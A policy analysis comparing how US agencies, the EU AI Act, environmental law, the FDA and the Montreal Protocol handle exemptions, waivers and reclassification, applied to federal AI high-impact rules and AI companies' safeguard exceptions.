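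PATTERN is an algorithm that estimates how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend. In the 2025 inventory, one Justice Department office listed it as high-impact, an entry that FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* describes, and another listed it as not high-impact. OMB classifies uses rather than tools, so both labels could be right if the offices used PATTERN for different things, but Brookings judged that the entries appeared to describe the same use. The Regulatory Review's *Addressing an Algorithmic PATTERN of Bias* (2022) explains that early release is available only to prisoners in PATTERN's minimum-risk and low-risk groups. If a score normally determines who is eligible for release, it is hard to see how it would not be a principal basis for the decision, and OMB's list includes both recidivism and supervised release.

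Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared inventories from before and after the deadline:

- The Energy Department relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. Both were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.
- The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI records-management system. Its one remaining deployed high-impact use had not yet met every requirement.
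- The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to "pre-deployment" or retired them, which freed them from the requirements.

An agency that retires a system because it cannot make it safe is doing what OMB asked. An agency that moves a system back to pre-deployment also complies if staff stop using it, though nobody can confirm that from an inventory. When an agency relabels a system, the system keeps running, so whether the agency complies depends on whether the new label is correct. The Energy Department also reported a rare waiver, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that it classed as not high-impact, but the tool did not need a waiver if that label was right.

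DHS missed the deadline and updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that CBP, the more cautious agency in January, had downgraded an identity-checking app for travellers. CBP gave no reason and deleted the information it had published about the app's safeguards. ICE moved a licence-plate tool that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had been marked "in-progress". The change meant that, at least on paper, ICE no longer had to finish those safeguards.

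The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, it had flagged four uses under the Biden rules, and none of them kept the stricter label. One was a tool for reports about the safety of migrant children released from the department's care. In 2024, HHS wrote that the tool would recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS determined that this use was not high-impact. HHS may have narrowed the tool or only changed its description. It also plans to have AI make "the first cut" at scoring essays for nursing scholarships, and did not list that use even as presumed high-impact.

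However, when Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the government's 2024 and 2025 inventories, it found that 85% of those flagged in 2024 kept an equivalent label. Thirty-two lost the label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and eight gained it. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency argued that the output was not a principal basis for a decision or action. Brookings matched uses by agency and name, so it would have missed any that an agency had renamed.

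### Why many of the findings may be right

OMB's list is bound to be too broad because it sorts uses by field before anyone has looked at a particular system. Software that corrects the grammar of a job advertisement is AI used in hiring, but it does not decide who gets the job. If agencies could not rebut the presumption that listed uses are high-impact, they would have to test software like this, and they have little time to spare. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

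The Energy Department's decision on Copilot is also easy to defend, because most people use an office assistant to draft emails and summarise documents. But the same assistant will summarise a job applicant's file if asked, and a single label for "Copilot" cannot cover both uses.

Excessive caution also has drawbacks. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact, and OPM's *hey siri hire a federal employee* puts the average time to fill a federal job at 87 days. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that clearer guidance was a step forward, but objected that AI could now assess and recommend candidates without any of the required safeguards. He and OPM agree that a high-impact label does not forbid a use, so there is less reason to avoid the label when in doubt.

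NASA offers the best defence of a low count. It reported 425 AI uses and classed one as high-impact. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren said most of the agency's AI is still in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. NASA had identified three uses as potentially high-impact but concluded after assessment that they did not meet the criteria. Dooren said every use on the list had gone through an impact assessment.

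If so, NASA assessed the risk before it chose the label, which is the right order. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, and Anex-Ries noted that its published justifications ran to two sentences. The two agencies report similar proportions of high-impact AI, but NASA has given outsiders much better reason to believe its figure. Nobody outside the government can say what share of all the determinations is correct.

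### Companies that classify themselves under the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the company that supplies an AI system makes the first decision about its category. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, among them recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Article 6(3) lets a supplier conclude that its system is not high-risk, despite being meant for a listed use, if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

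- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it only prepares the ground for an assessment.

The last description could cover many systems, since almost any AI that helps with a decision does preparatory work for it. But under the Act, a system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. M-25-21 has no such limit. A tool that scores job applicants would almost certainly profile them, so its supplier could not use Article 6(3), whereas an American agency following OPM's advice might find the same tool not high-impact.

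A supplier that uses Article 6(3) must document its assessment before putting the system on the market and hand it to the authorities if they ask. National authorities can reassess the system and fine a supplier that misclassified it to escape the rules. The Act also requires the supplier to register the system in an EU database, even though the supplier has concluded that it is not high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty to reduce paperwork. The European Parliament and the member states kept the duty in the amendments they agreed in 2026.

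Registration matters because an authority can only ask for an assessment if it knows the system exists. The 2026 amendments also postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses until December 2027, so there is no record yet of how often suppliers classify their own systems as not high-risk or how often they are wrong.

### Factories that leave the strict class

The Clean Air Act sets a similar threshold in numbers. A plant is a "major source" of toxic air pollution if it emits, or could emit, at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Major sources must keep their emissions as low as those of the best-performing plants of their type. Smaller plants are "area sources" and face lighter standards or, in some industries, none.

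From 1995, the EPA's "once in, always in" policy required a plant that was a major source when a standard first took effect to meet that standard permanently. The agency withdrew the policy in a memo in January 2018 and confirmed the change in a rule in 2020. Since then, a plant has been able to become an area source at any time by accepting an enforceable limit that keeps its emissions below the major-source thresholds.

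The EPA argued that Congress had put no time limit on reclassification, and that plants would now have a reason to cut their pollution below the threshold. Environmental groups replied that many plants were below it only because of the strict standard. Suppose a plant emitted 40 tons of a pollutant and the standard forced it down to 2. Once reclassified, the plant might lawfully go back up to just under 10 tons, unless another rule stopped it. In 2024 the EPA accepted part of this objection and required major sources of seven especially persistent pollutants, including mercury, to keep meeting certain standards even after reclassification. Congress repealed that rule in June 2025, using a law that also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar one unless a new law authorizes it.

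The environmental groups' argument also applies to AI. A system may have a clean record because the high-impact label forced its owner to test it, train its operators and hear appeals. If the agency cites that record to show that the system was never high-impact, it may end the practices that produced the record. A plant that leaves the strict class has an emissions limit that regulators can enforce, while an agency that determines its system is not high-impact only describes how its staff intend to review the AI's output.

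### Software that advises doctors

Medical regulation has a test much like OPM's. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress decided that some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. To qualify, the software must support a professional's decision using medical information, such as a patient's record, and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without having to rely primarily on the software. A developer that believes its product qualifies can sell it without notifying the FDA.

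The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted this exclusion narrowly. The agency reasoned that people tend to accept a computer's suggestion, especially under time pressure, so it generally did not exclude software that supports urgent decisions or gives a risk score for a specific disease. In January 2026 it said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense. The FDA thus changed how much software escapes review without any change to the statute.

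Congress allowed the FDA to bring an excluded type of software back under the device rules if the agency finds the software reasonably likely to cause serious harm to health. The FDA must first publish a proposal and take comments. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer can reverse a determination more quickly, but works for the agency that wants to use the system.

### Making the easy route harder to misuse

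OMB could require the same paperwork for a determination as for a waiver: the chief AI officer's signature, a risk assessment of the specific system, a report within 30 days and a yearly check. Officials would then have no reason to prefer one route for its convenience. The chief AI officer could end up with too many determinations to review for minor tools such as grammar checkers. But OMB already encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, and one determination could cover a whole group of them. The Transportation Department already treats determinations and waivers somewhat alike. FedScoop's survey of agency plans describes a committee there that advises the chief AI officer on a system's possible effects, and a single database that tracks both.

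An agency's decision deserves more suspicion when it removes the high-impact label from a system that already had it. Agencies do mislabel harmless systems and should be able to correct the error, so a "once in, always in" rule would be too rigid for AI. But OMB could require agencies to state what has changed, in the system or in their understanding of it, and to leave the old safeguard entries on the public record. It could also bar agencies from returning a fully operational system to pilot status unless they reduce its scale. Under that rule, ICE would have had to explain what was limited about a licence-plate tool it had been using for months.

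Outside reviewers can catch errors that an agency does not want to find. In January 2026, the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir to pilot fraud detection in pandemic loans. Its managers told the agency's inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent and OMB's list includes fraud detection. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September that the inspector general disagreed and found that the SBA had also left the pilot out of its inventory. The SBA agreed to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. But the review came after the agency had turned the pilot into a formal programme, as SBA (2026) announced in July.

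Reviewers would need to check only a random sample of determinations. If 12 of the 46 determinations at DHS were wrong, an inspector who examined ten at random would have only about a 3% chance of missing all the wrong ones. The sample has to include uses that an agency never listed as presumed high-impact, or agencies will learn to skip the determination.

Another option is to change the test. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process. In the example of the 500 job applications, the ranking is plainly part of it. Her test would cover far more systems, including many that matter little, so it would work best if agencies had lighter duties for those. If every covered system had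 to meet the full set of safeguards, agencies would soon ask for many waivers.

If OMB keeps "principal basis", it could at least make agencies test their claims about human review. An agency could give a sample of files to a second official who does not see the AI's output, and compare the two sets of decisions. It could also plant a few errors in the AI's summaries and count how many the reviewers catch. An agency whose reviewers miss most of the planted errors should not be able to claim that their independent judgement is the real basis for its decisions.

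## What an applicant must show, and who decides

Once officials decide that a rule covers a system, its owner can still ask for an exception, but must give a reason that the rule allows. Lawyers call such a reason a ground. The choice of grounds largely determines how many applicants can get an exception, because everyone who can truthfully give the same reason has an equal claim to one. Thousands of factory owners can say that pollution controls are expensive, but very few can say that they use a process the regulator didn't know about when it wrote the rule.

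### Plants that the regulator never studied

The Clean Water Act of 1972 required the EPA to limit the waste that factories discharge into rivers, lakes and the sea. The agency had to quickly set limits for whole categories of plants, based on what good plants already achieved. For electroplating, it sent questionnaires to 500 plants and got some of the information it wanted from about 200. Its staff visited 82, and it calculated the limits from data on 25, as the U.S. Supreme Court later recounted.

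Limits made this way were bound to fit some plants badly, so the EPA offered a variance to any plant that was "fundamentally different" from those it had considered. A plant that gets this variance must meet a limit set for that plant instead of the national one. The new limit can be stricter than the national one, and any interested person may ask for a stricter one.

The test appears in the eCFR's *Criteria and Standards for Determining Fundamentally Different Factors*, the online text of the current regulation. Whoever asks for the variance has to make the case for it. A plant that wants a weaker limit must show that:

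- it differs in a listed respect, such as the content or volume of its waste, its age, size or manufacturing process, or the energy that treatment would take;
- meeting the national limit would cost it wholly out of proportion to what the EPA had assumed, or would do fundamentally more environmental harm of some other kind, such as air pollution;
- the limit it wants is no weaker than the difference justifies.

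The EPA will not accept a plant's inability to pay, or to install the equipment in time, as grounds for a waiver. It also rejects claims that no plant could meet the limit, which belong in a lawsuit against the limit itself. A plant also cannot argue that its waste does little harm to the local river. Before 1972 regulators had relied on water-quality standards for each river, with poor results, so Congress chose to regulate what came out of the pipe instead.

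Few plants passed this test. By 1977, 50 of 4,000 major dischargers had applied and the EPA had granted two variances. By 1984 it had granted four. None went to plants that discharge into public sewers, though about 40 of those plants had requests pending. A narrow test would keep these numbers low, but the backlog suggests that the EPA was also slow.

### Why inability to pay was not enough

In 1977 the EPA set pollution limits for coal mines and for quarries that produce crushed stone, sand and gravel. Companies sued, and an appeals court ruled that the agency had to consider whether each applicant could afford to comply. The decision affected about 4,800 crushed-stone sites and 6,000 coal facilities. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed it 8–0 in *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980).

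The EPA had let a plant seek a variance on financial grounds only if compliance would cost it several times what the agency had assumed for the industry, because that would mean the agency had missed something. A plant that could not afford the normal cost had no such grounds. The EPA had already weighed that cost against the benefit of cleaner water and judged it worth paying, regardless of any one owner's finances.

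The court also considered the purpose of the limits. The EPA had based them on the better plants, so the worst plants had to improve or close. Congress knew this when it passed the law, because a government report had predicted 200 to 300 closures. A variance for plants that could not afford to meet the limits would have let them keep the practices the EPA had rejected. Senator Gaylord Nelson had warned that powerful interests would exploit economic variances until "exceptions to pollution cleanup can become the rule".

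Congress dealt with hardship in other ways. It offered cheap loans that helped small businesses comply. It also told the EPA to investigate when an employer blamed pollution limits for threatened layoffs, partly to discourage companies from bluffing. A legislature worried about small AI developers could likewise pay for their safety tests and leave the testing requirement unchanged.

Congress sometimes accepted inability to pay as a ground for relief. The Act sets later, stricter limits based on the best available technology, and it lets the EPA relax them for a plant that does as much as it can afford and keeps making progress. The plant must first meet the basic limits, so the public has some protection even if the EPA is generous. In 1977 Congress withdrew this concession for toxic pollutants.

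### Toxic pollutants and the limits of 1987

Under the 1977 amendment, the EPA "may not modify" its requirements for any pollutant on the toxic list. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that this also ruled out the variance for fundamentally different plants. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. NRDC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Byron White reasoned for the majority that "modify" could not cover every change, since the EPA had to be able to correct its own mistakes. He saw the variance as such a correction, because the agency could have put the unusual plant in its own category if it had known about it from the start.

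Justice Thurgood Marshall did not think the two procedures were equivalent. Suppose a plant shows that its process makes waste harder to treat than the EPA had assumed, and the agency sets a weaker limit for that plant. Ten other plants might use the same process and treat their waste much better. If the EPA wrote one limit for all eleven, it would base the limit on the best of them, and the applicant would have to meet it. An agency that examines only the applicant does not find out how well the others treat their waste. Marshall added that exceptions are inappropriate where "small errors could lead to irreversible or catastrophic results". He gave the example of a river in which slightly more pollution makes it impossible for fish to live.

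His point about the ten other plants applies to almost any case-by-case exception, and an agency can partly address it by looking for similar applicants before it decides. The point about catastrophe applies to fewer AI rules, but it is a strong reason to allow no variances from rules such as the security requirements for a model whose theft nobody could undo.

In 1987 Congress accepted the variance for toxic pollutants but wrote much tighter terms into the Act. According to the text on GovInfo, the government's online library of laws, these terms cover the stricter limits and plants that discharge into public sewers:

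- The difference cannot be one of cost. The EPA's regulation still lists cost, but the statute prevails where the two conflict.
- The plant must apply within 180 days after the EPA sets or revises the limit.
- It may use only evidence that it gave the EPA while the agency was writing the limit, or that it had no reasonable opportunity to submit then.
- The substitute limit may be no weaker than the difference justifies.
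- The plant must obey the national limit while it waits, and the EPA must decide within 180 days.

The restriction on evidence gives companies a reason to speak up early. Otherwise, a plant could keep quiet about its unusual process while the EPA was drafting the limit, then ask for special treatment once its competitors were bound by it. Because a plant that stays silent can't raise the argument later, the EPA hears about unusual cases while it can still write a category for them. Applicants must also comply while they wait for a decision, so they gain nothing by filing a hopeless application.

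A narrow ground for an exception can still be unfair. Another clause in the same part of the Act lets the EPA relax certain limits for discharges into deep ocean water, but only for plants that held one of two permits, which the clause identifies by number. The owner had to spend at least $250,000 a year for ten years on pollution research, and the EPA had to find that the case was unique and would set no precedent. The exception could not spread to other plants, because Congress had picked the beneficiaries. The compulsory research spending also resembles the side payments that Epstein complains of. Competitors did at least have a say, because the EPA could not issue the permit if a comparable American plant showed that it would suffer a competitive disadvantage.

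### Studies of new drugs in children

Doctors long gave children medicines that companies had tested only on adults. Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, a company that seeks approval for a new drug, or for a new use of an old one, must usually study it in children too. The FDA can waive the studies entirely on three grounds:

- They are impossible or highly impracticable, for example because almost no children have the disease, as with prostate cancer.
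- Strong evidence suggests that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective in children.
- The drug offers children no meaningful benefit over existing treatments, and few of them are likely to take it.

If the problem affects only some ages, the FDA can waive the studies for those ages alone. It can also grant a partial waiver when a company has made reasonable attempts to produce a version that young children can take, such as a syrup, and failed. That waiver covers only the ages that need that version. When the FDA waives a study because the drug appears unsafe or ineffective in children, the reason must be on the label, which gives doctors some of the information the study would have provided.

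Expense is not on the list. "Highly impracticable" can be read broadly, and a company could try to argue that a costly study qualifies, but it would have to explain why its study is harder than the studies other companies manage to do.

The FDA can grant a deferral to a company that needs more time, which lets adults get the drug now though the company must still complete the children's studies. The grounds are looser than for a waiver. A deferral is available if the drug is ready for adults before the children's studies are finished, if researchers should gather more safety data before studying children, or if there is "another appropriate reason". Congress could leave that list open because a deferral does not cancel the duty to do the studies. The company must submit a plan and a timetable, with evidence that it is doing the studies or will do them promptly.

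If the FDA could only grant waivers and a useful drug was ready for adults first, the agency would have to either keep the drug from adults until the children's studies were finished or give up on those studies.

### An AI request under the water test

We can see how the water variance would work for AI by applying it to the hypothetical rule that requires ninety days of independent testing. Suppose the regulators who designed the test had studied only chatbots. A laboratory spends thirty days checking what kind of code the model can write, and human testers spend sixty days typing requests into a chat window to see whether it will help them break into a network.

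A small company then trains a model that writes control programs for factory robots. The rule covers the model because it exceeds the computing threshold and writes code. But the model accepts only engineering drawings and sensor readings, so nobody can chat with it. The company asks to skip the whole test and offers five arguments.

| The company's argument | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers cannot type requests into a model that has no chat window | Granted in part: twenty days of trials with doctored drawings and sensor readings replace the sixty days of chat | The regulators did not consider such models, and the substitute matches the difference |
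| The model is so unusual that the code tests are pointless too | Refused | It writes code, as chatbots do |
| The laboratory's fee would use up most of the company's cash | Refused | The fee is the normal one, which the regulators had already taken into account |
| A customer's factory opens next month | Refused | Lack of time might justify an extension, but not a weaker test |
| The customers are small factories that few attackers would bother with | Refused | A plant may not argue that its waste does little harm to the local river |

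The last refusal is the hardest to defend, because where a model runs affects how much damage it can do. A drafter might reasonably accept this ground if the company could prove that the model would not work anywhere else, but a promise about the first few customers is much weaker evidence.

The 1987 deadlines would need to change for AI. A plant must apply within 180 days after the EPA sets or revises a limit. This works because the variance is only for existing plants, not those built after the EPA proposes standards for new ones. Nearly every AI model is new, so the developer of a robot model trained two years after the rule took effect would miss the deadline, even though nobody could have told the regulator about the model earlier. The period could instead start on the day the developer first knew that its model would not suit the test. The regulator would also have to decide in far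 less than 180 days, because the developer could finish the ordinary test twice in that time.

The restriction on evidence would also work well in AI safety rules. If the company was already building robot models when the regulators asked for comments, it should have to explain why it did not mention the models then.

### The two grounds in M-25-21

The first ground for a waiver is that meeting a safeguard would increase risk overall. This exception rests on the rule's purpose of reducing risk, so it should stay fairly narrow. Suppose a veterans' hospital already uses AI to warn nurses of dangerous infections but has not finished the required tests. If the hospital switched the system off until the tests were done, patients might die.

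OMB requires a risk assessment of the specific system in its setting, but an agency that wants to skip testing may have little evidence of how often its system fails. The hospital could compare death rates before and after it introduced the warnings. An agency with a brand-new system would have no such record and should find this ground very hard to use.

The other ground, an unacceptable impediment to critical operations, need not involve safety. The waiver clause does not define an unacceptable impediment or require the officer to weigh it against the danger to the people affected. An agency can also create such an impediment through its own choices. If it lets AI take over processing benefit claims and the experienced clerks leave, switching the AI off would stop a critical operation. The agency's case for a waiver therefore grows stronger the longer it delays the safeguards. OMB could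 close this gap by refusing to count any dependence that an agency built up after the rule was issued in April 2025.

The waiver clause neither limits relief to what the problem justifies nor requires a substitute safeguard. Under the EPA's approach, an agency that could not run the standard test would have to run the best test it could.

Agencies may loosen the grounds further when they write their own procedures. OPM's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) lets an office that "cannot meet" a safeguard request a waiver, and requires a justification, "including technical or operational constraints". The plan does not repeat OMB's two grounds, which still bind the agency, so an official could complete the request without addressing either. It improves on OMB's waiver clause by asking for proposed mitigations. It also asks for a timeline for full compliance "if applicable",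 so an office that will comply late uses the same procedure as one that can never comply. The FDA would give the late office a deferral and hold it to the date.

### A rival's conduct as a ground

OpenAI allows itself to weaken its safeguards if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. When it announced this exception in April 2025, OpenAI set four conditions. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

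OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* discusses this under the heading "Marginal risk". If criminals can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before and are just as burdensome. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic relied on a similar one in 2025. But it closely resembles the argument about the local river that the EPA refuses to consider. Each of ten factories on a river can truthfully say that its own waste makes little difference, even if their combined waste kills the fish.

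AI developers could reach the same result. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, and three careful rivals each calculate that relaxing a filter would add little to the total risk. If all three relax their filters, criminals have four poorly guarded models to choose from, and withdrawing the first would no longer help much. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival does not prevent this, because it ties the safeguards to the weakest competitor and not to the size of the danger.

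Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The promise of a public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of the four conditions, because it would let outsiders dispute the company's reasoning. None of the conditions requires anyone outside OpenAI to agree, or OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later adds some.

In August 2026, in response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced tighter monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% and reported that the company was rewriting the whole framework. An overhead that large might tempt a company to use the clause if a competitor did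 not bear it.

### Access for vetted users

AI companies train and filter their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into computers. These restrictions also hinder people who defend networks or study diseases, so some companies relax them for users they have vetted.

The logic is similar to that of the water variance. A company sets its ordinary restrictions for users it knows nothing about, and a hospital's security team differs from them in a relevant way. If the exception went no further than that difference justified, the team could use the model to look for flaws in the hospital's own systems, but the restrictions on biology would still apply. Being a large customer would not be grounds for an exception.

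These programmes can grow to cover too many people if the company considers only who the applicant is. Many people work in computer security, and most of them do not need every restriction lifted. An exemption for a particular task is narrower, and the company can later compare that task with what the user did.

Mistakes are also hard to reverse. The EPA can tighten a plant's limit next year, but a company that closes a dishonest user's account cannot undo what the model has already done. This matters more as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A company offering such a model needs to keep monitoring how customers use it after approving them. But the company also earns money from those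 customers, which gives it a reason to monitor them less closely.

### Deciders with a stake in the outcome

M-25-21 bars the chief AI officer from delegating waivers, so project managers cannot waive the safeguards on their own projects, and Congress and the press have one person to question. But the officer is not necessarily independent, because OMB also tells them to promote the adoption of AI and to "champion" the agency's AI goals. Refusing a waiver may require the officer to switch off a system whose use they are supposed to promote.

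The roles can overlap closely, as they do at OPM, where one person is both chief information officer and chief AI officer. The information office employs the engineers who build the agency's AI systems and, by its own account, "aggressively provisioned" AI assistants to all of OPM's office staff. Requests for waivers go to a board with the same officer as vice-chair. The agency's director chairs the board, and its top lawyer and privacy official are members. The officer therefore does not decide alone, but none of these officials comes from outside the agency.

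At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations about safeguards, and the company's leaders decide. Those leaders stand to gain if a product goes on sale sooner, and much of the harm from a bad decision would fall on people outside the company.

The usual objection, that outsiders do not know enough to decide, has some merit. The EPA needed a variance because it had based national limits on a few dozen plants and knew little about the rest. An outside official might misjudge an AI system for the same reason, or take so long to understand it that the decision came too late. Outsiders also have their own biases. People blame a regulator when a product it approved hurts someone, but seldom when others suffer because it refused a useful one, so it may refuse too often.

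For the water variance, however, the plant supplies the facts, because it knows its own machinery best, and has to persuade an agency that does not profit from the answer. A plant that cannot explain why it is different does not get the variance. Waivers of children's drug studies work similarly. The company provides the evidence, and FDA staff decide after consulting an internal committee with expertise in children's medicine, ethics and statistics. AI companies could provide evidence in the same way, but outsiders would find it harder to check. EPA staff could visit a plant and sample its waste water, whereas reviewers checking a developer's claims about a model need access to the model and enough computing power to test it.

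Congress also divided the decision on water variances between state and federal governments. Under the procedure in EPA (2020), a state official can reject a request alone but can only forward a favourable view to the EPA, which needs the state's agreement to grant the variance. Neither a state that wants to protect a local employer nor a federal official who wants to help a friend in the industry can therefore grant one alone. For plants that discharge into public sewers, EPA guidance adds public notice and a chance to comment before the agency decides. By contrast, the Clean Air Act lets the president personally exempt plants from limits on toxic air pollution.

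OMB could easily adopt the same arrangement. The chief AI officer must now act "in coordination with other relevant officials", which does not clearly give any of them a veto. OMB could let the officer refuse a waiver alone but require a second signature to grant one. The second signer would be the agency's civil rights or privacy official or, for the riskiest systems, someone at another agency. Agencies already have to arrange an independent review of high-impact uses before they accept the risk, so someone who understands the system should be easy to find. In an emergency the officer could sign first, and the waiver would lapse after a week unless a second official signed it.

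## Time limits, renewal and lapse

Officials often miss a waiver's renewal date because they are busy or because any decision would annoy someone. The outcome then depends on the default, which is the result the rule prescribes if nobody acts.

### Water variances that end if nobody reviews them

American states set standards for their own rivers and lakes, such as a maximum level of mercury, in addition to the national limits for each type of factory. Some waters can't meet their standard for years, whatever the local factories and sewage works do. The state may then adopt a variance for a particular discharger or stretch of water. The variance applies for a stated period and needs the EPA's approval.

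EPA (1990) assumed that no variance would last more than three years, the interval at which states review their water standards, but a city can take longer than that to plan and build a new sewage works. EPA's *Water Quality Standards Regulatory Revisions* (2015) set no maximum. Under the current text, eCFR's *Water quality standards variances*, a variance may last only as long as the state needs to reach the "highest attainable condition", roughly the cleanest that the water can feasibly become in that time. If the variance lasts longer than five years, the state must re-evaluate that condition at least every five years, say in advance how it will consult the public, and send the EPA the results within 30 days of finishing.

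If the state skips the re-evaluation or fails to send the results, the variance stops being the applicable standard under the Clean Water Act, without the EPA having to revoke it. The state has to keep the original standard on its books throughout, so there is always a standard to return to.

A re-evaluation can make the variance stricter but never weaker. If the state finds in year five that the water could be cleaner than it first thought, the stricter figure applies. When the variance ends, the state may adopt another, but it has to prove the need again. For a variance that covers a whole stretch of water, it must also document how far people carried out the measures against diffuse pollution, such as runoff from fields, and what they achieved.

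Whether a variance lapses depends on what the state does, not on how fast the EPA replies, so a state that does its work on time cannot lose a variance because of an EPA backlog. Factories that benefit from the variance also have a reason to press the state to finish on time. A lapse is probably less abrupt than it sounds, because a factory's enforceable limits are in its discharge permit, which the state would still have to revise.

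### Lead exemptions that outlive their dates

The European Union restricts ten hazardous substances in electrical and electronic equipment. Lead, for instance, may normally make up no more than 0.1% of any material. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can exempt a specific use if substitutes are impracticable or unreliable, or would do more harm than good overall. Every exemption has an expiry date, and companies must apply to renew one at least 18 months before it expires.

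An exemption expires on its set date only if nobody applies in time to renew it. According to the European Commission's *Exemptions Procedure*, if someone does apply, the exemption stays valid until the Commission decides, and companies get another 12 to 18 months if it refuses. By contrast, equipment that needs a new exemption has to comply with the rules until the Commission grants one.

The European Commission says a decision usually takes 18 to 24 months. It took far longer to decide on exemptions for the lead that manufacturers add to steel, aluminium and copper, often to make the metal easier to cut. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) .../… of 8.9.2025 amending Directive 2011/65/EU* (2025) gives the dates. Companies applied for renewal in December 2019 and January 2020, and the main exemptions were due to end in May and July 2021. Consultants finished one study in February 2022 and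 another, on further types of equipment, in April 2024. The Commission decided in September 2025, when the exemptions had remained in force for more than four years past their end dates. It had also received requests in January 2020 to renew an exemption for lead in certain solders, and did not decide on those until 2025.

The delay prolonged the exemption for lead in aluminium, which was due to end in May 2021. A review in 2016 had already found manufacturers switching to lead-free aluminium for machined parts. By 2025 the Commission had concluded that most kinds of equipment no longer needed the exemption, but it gave their makers the maximum 18 months to adjust, so the exemption will last into 2027.

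Experts from the member states complained that applicants had supplied too little information. The Commission therefore set short new terms and warned that it would have to consider refusing renewal if the data were still incomplete next time. But a short term has little force when, by default, applying for renewal cancels the expiry date. The new decisions took effect on 11 December 2025. By 16 December companies had applied to renew many of the exemptions, according to GreenSoft Technology's *Update on Recent Changes to EU RoHS Annex III Exemption Renewals and* (2026).

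The European default has some justification. A company that applies on time should not have to stop selling its products because the Commission's consultants are slow, and makers of industrial instruments need time to redesign and retest them. But applicants gain from every month of delay, including delay caused by their own weak applications. The EU could keep most of this protection by extending an exemption only for applicants whose evidence is complete, and for no more than a year.

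### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has banned developed countries from producing or importing it since 2005, and developing countries since 2015, except for uses that the treaty's members agree are critical.

This exception was very large at first. Pesticide Action Network objected in *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004) that American consumption would rise in the year the ban began, to about 9,400 tons, or 37% of the 1991 level. Countries asked for 18,700 tonnes for 2005 in more than 140 nominations. The members approved 16,050 tonnes, according to UN News' *Parties to UN-backed treaty further reduce use of ozone-destroying pesticide* (2005). Approvals then fell almost every year. Most of the later figures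 below come from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), and the last comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

| Year of use | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 |
| 2008 | 6,990 |
| 2011 | 2,343 |
| 2014 | 484 |
| 2015 | 745 |
| 2018 | 244 |
| 2021 | 70 |
| 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 2.85 |

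The rise in 2015 came when developing countries reached their own deadline and could apply for the first time. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel received its last nomination in 2025 and none in 2026, according to its *2026 TEAP Progress Report*.

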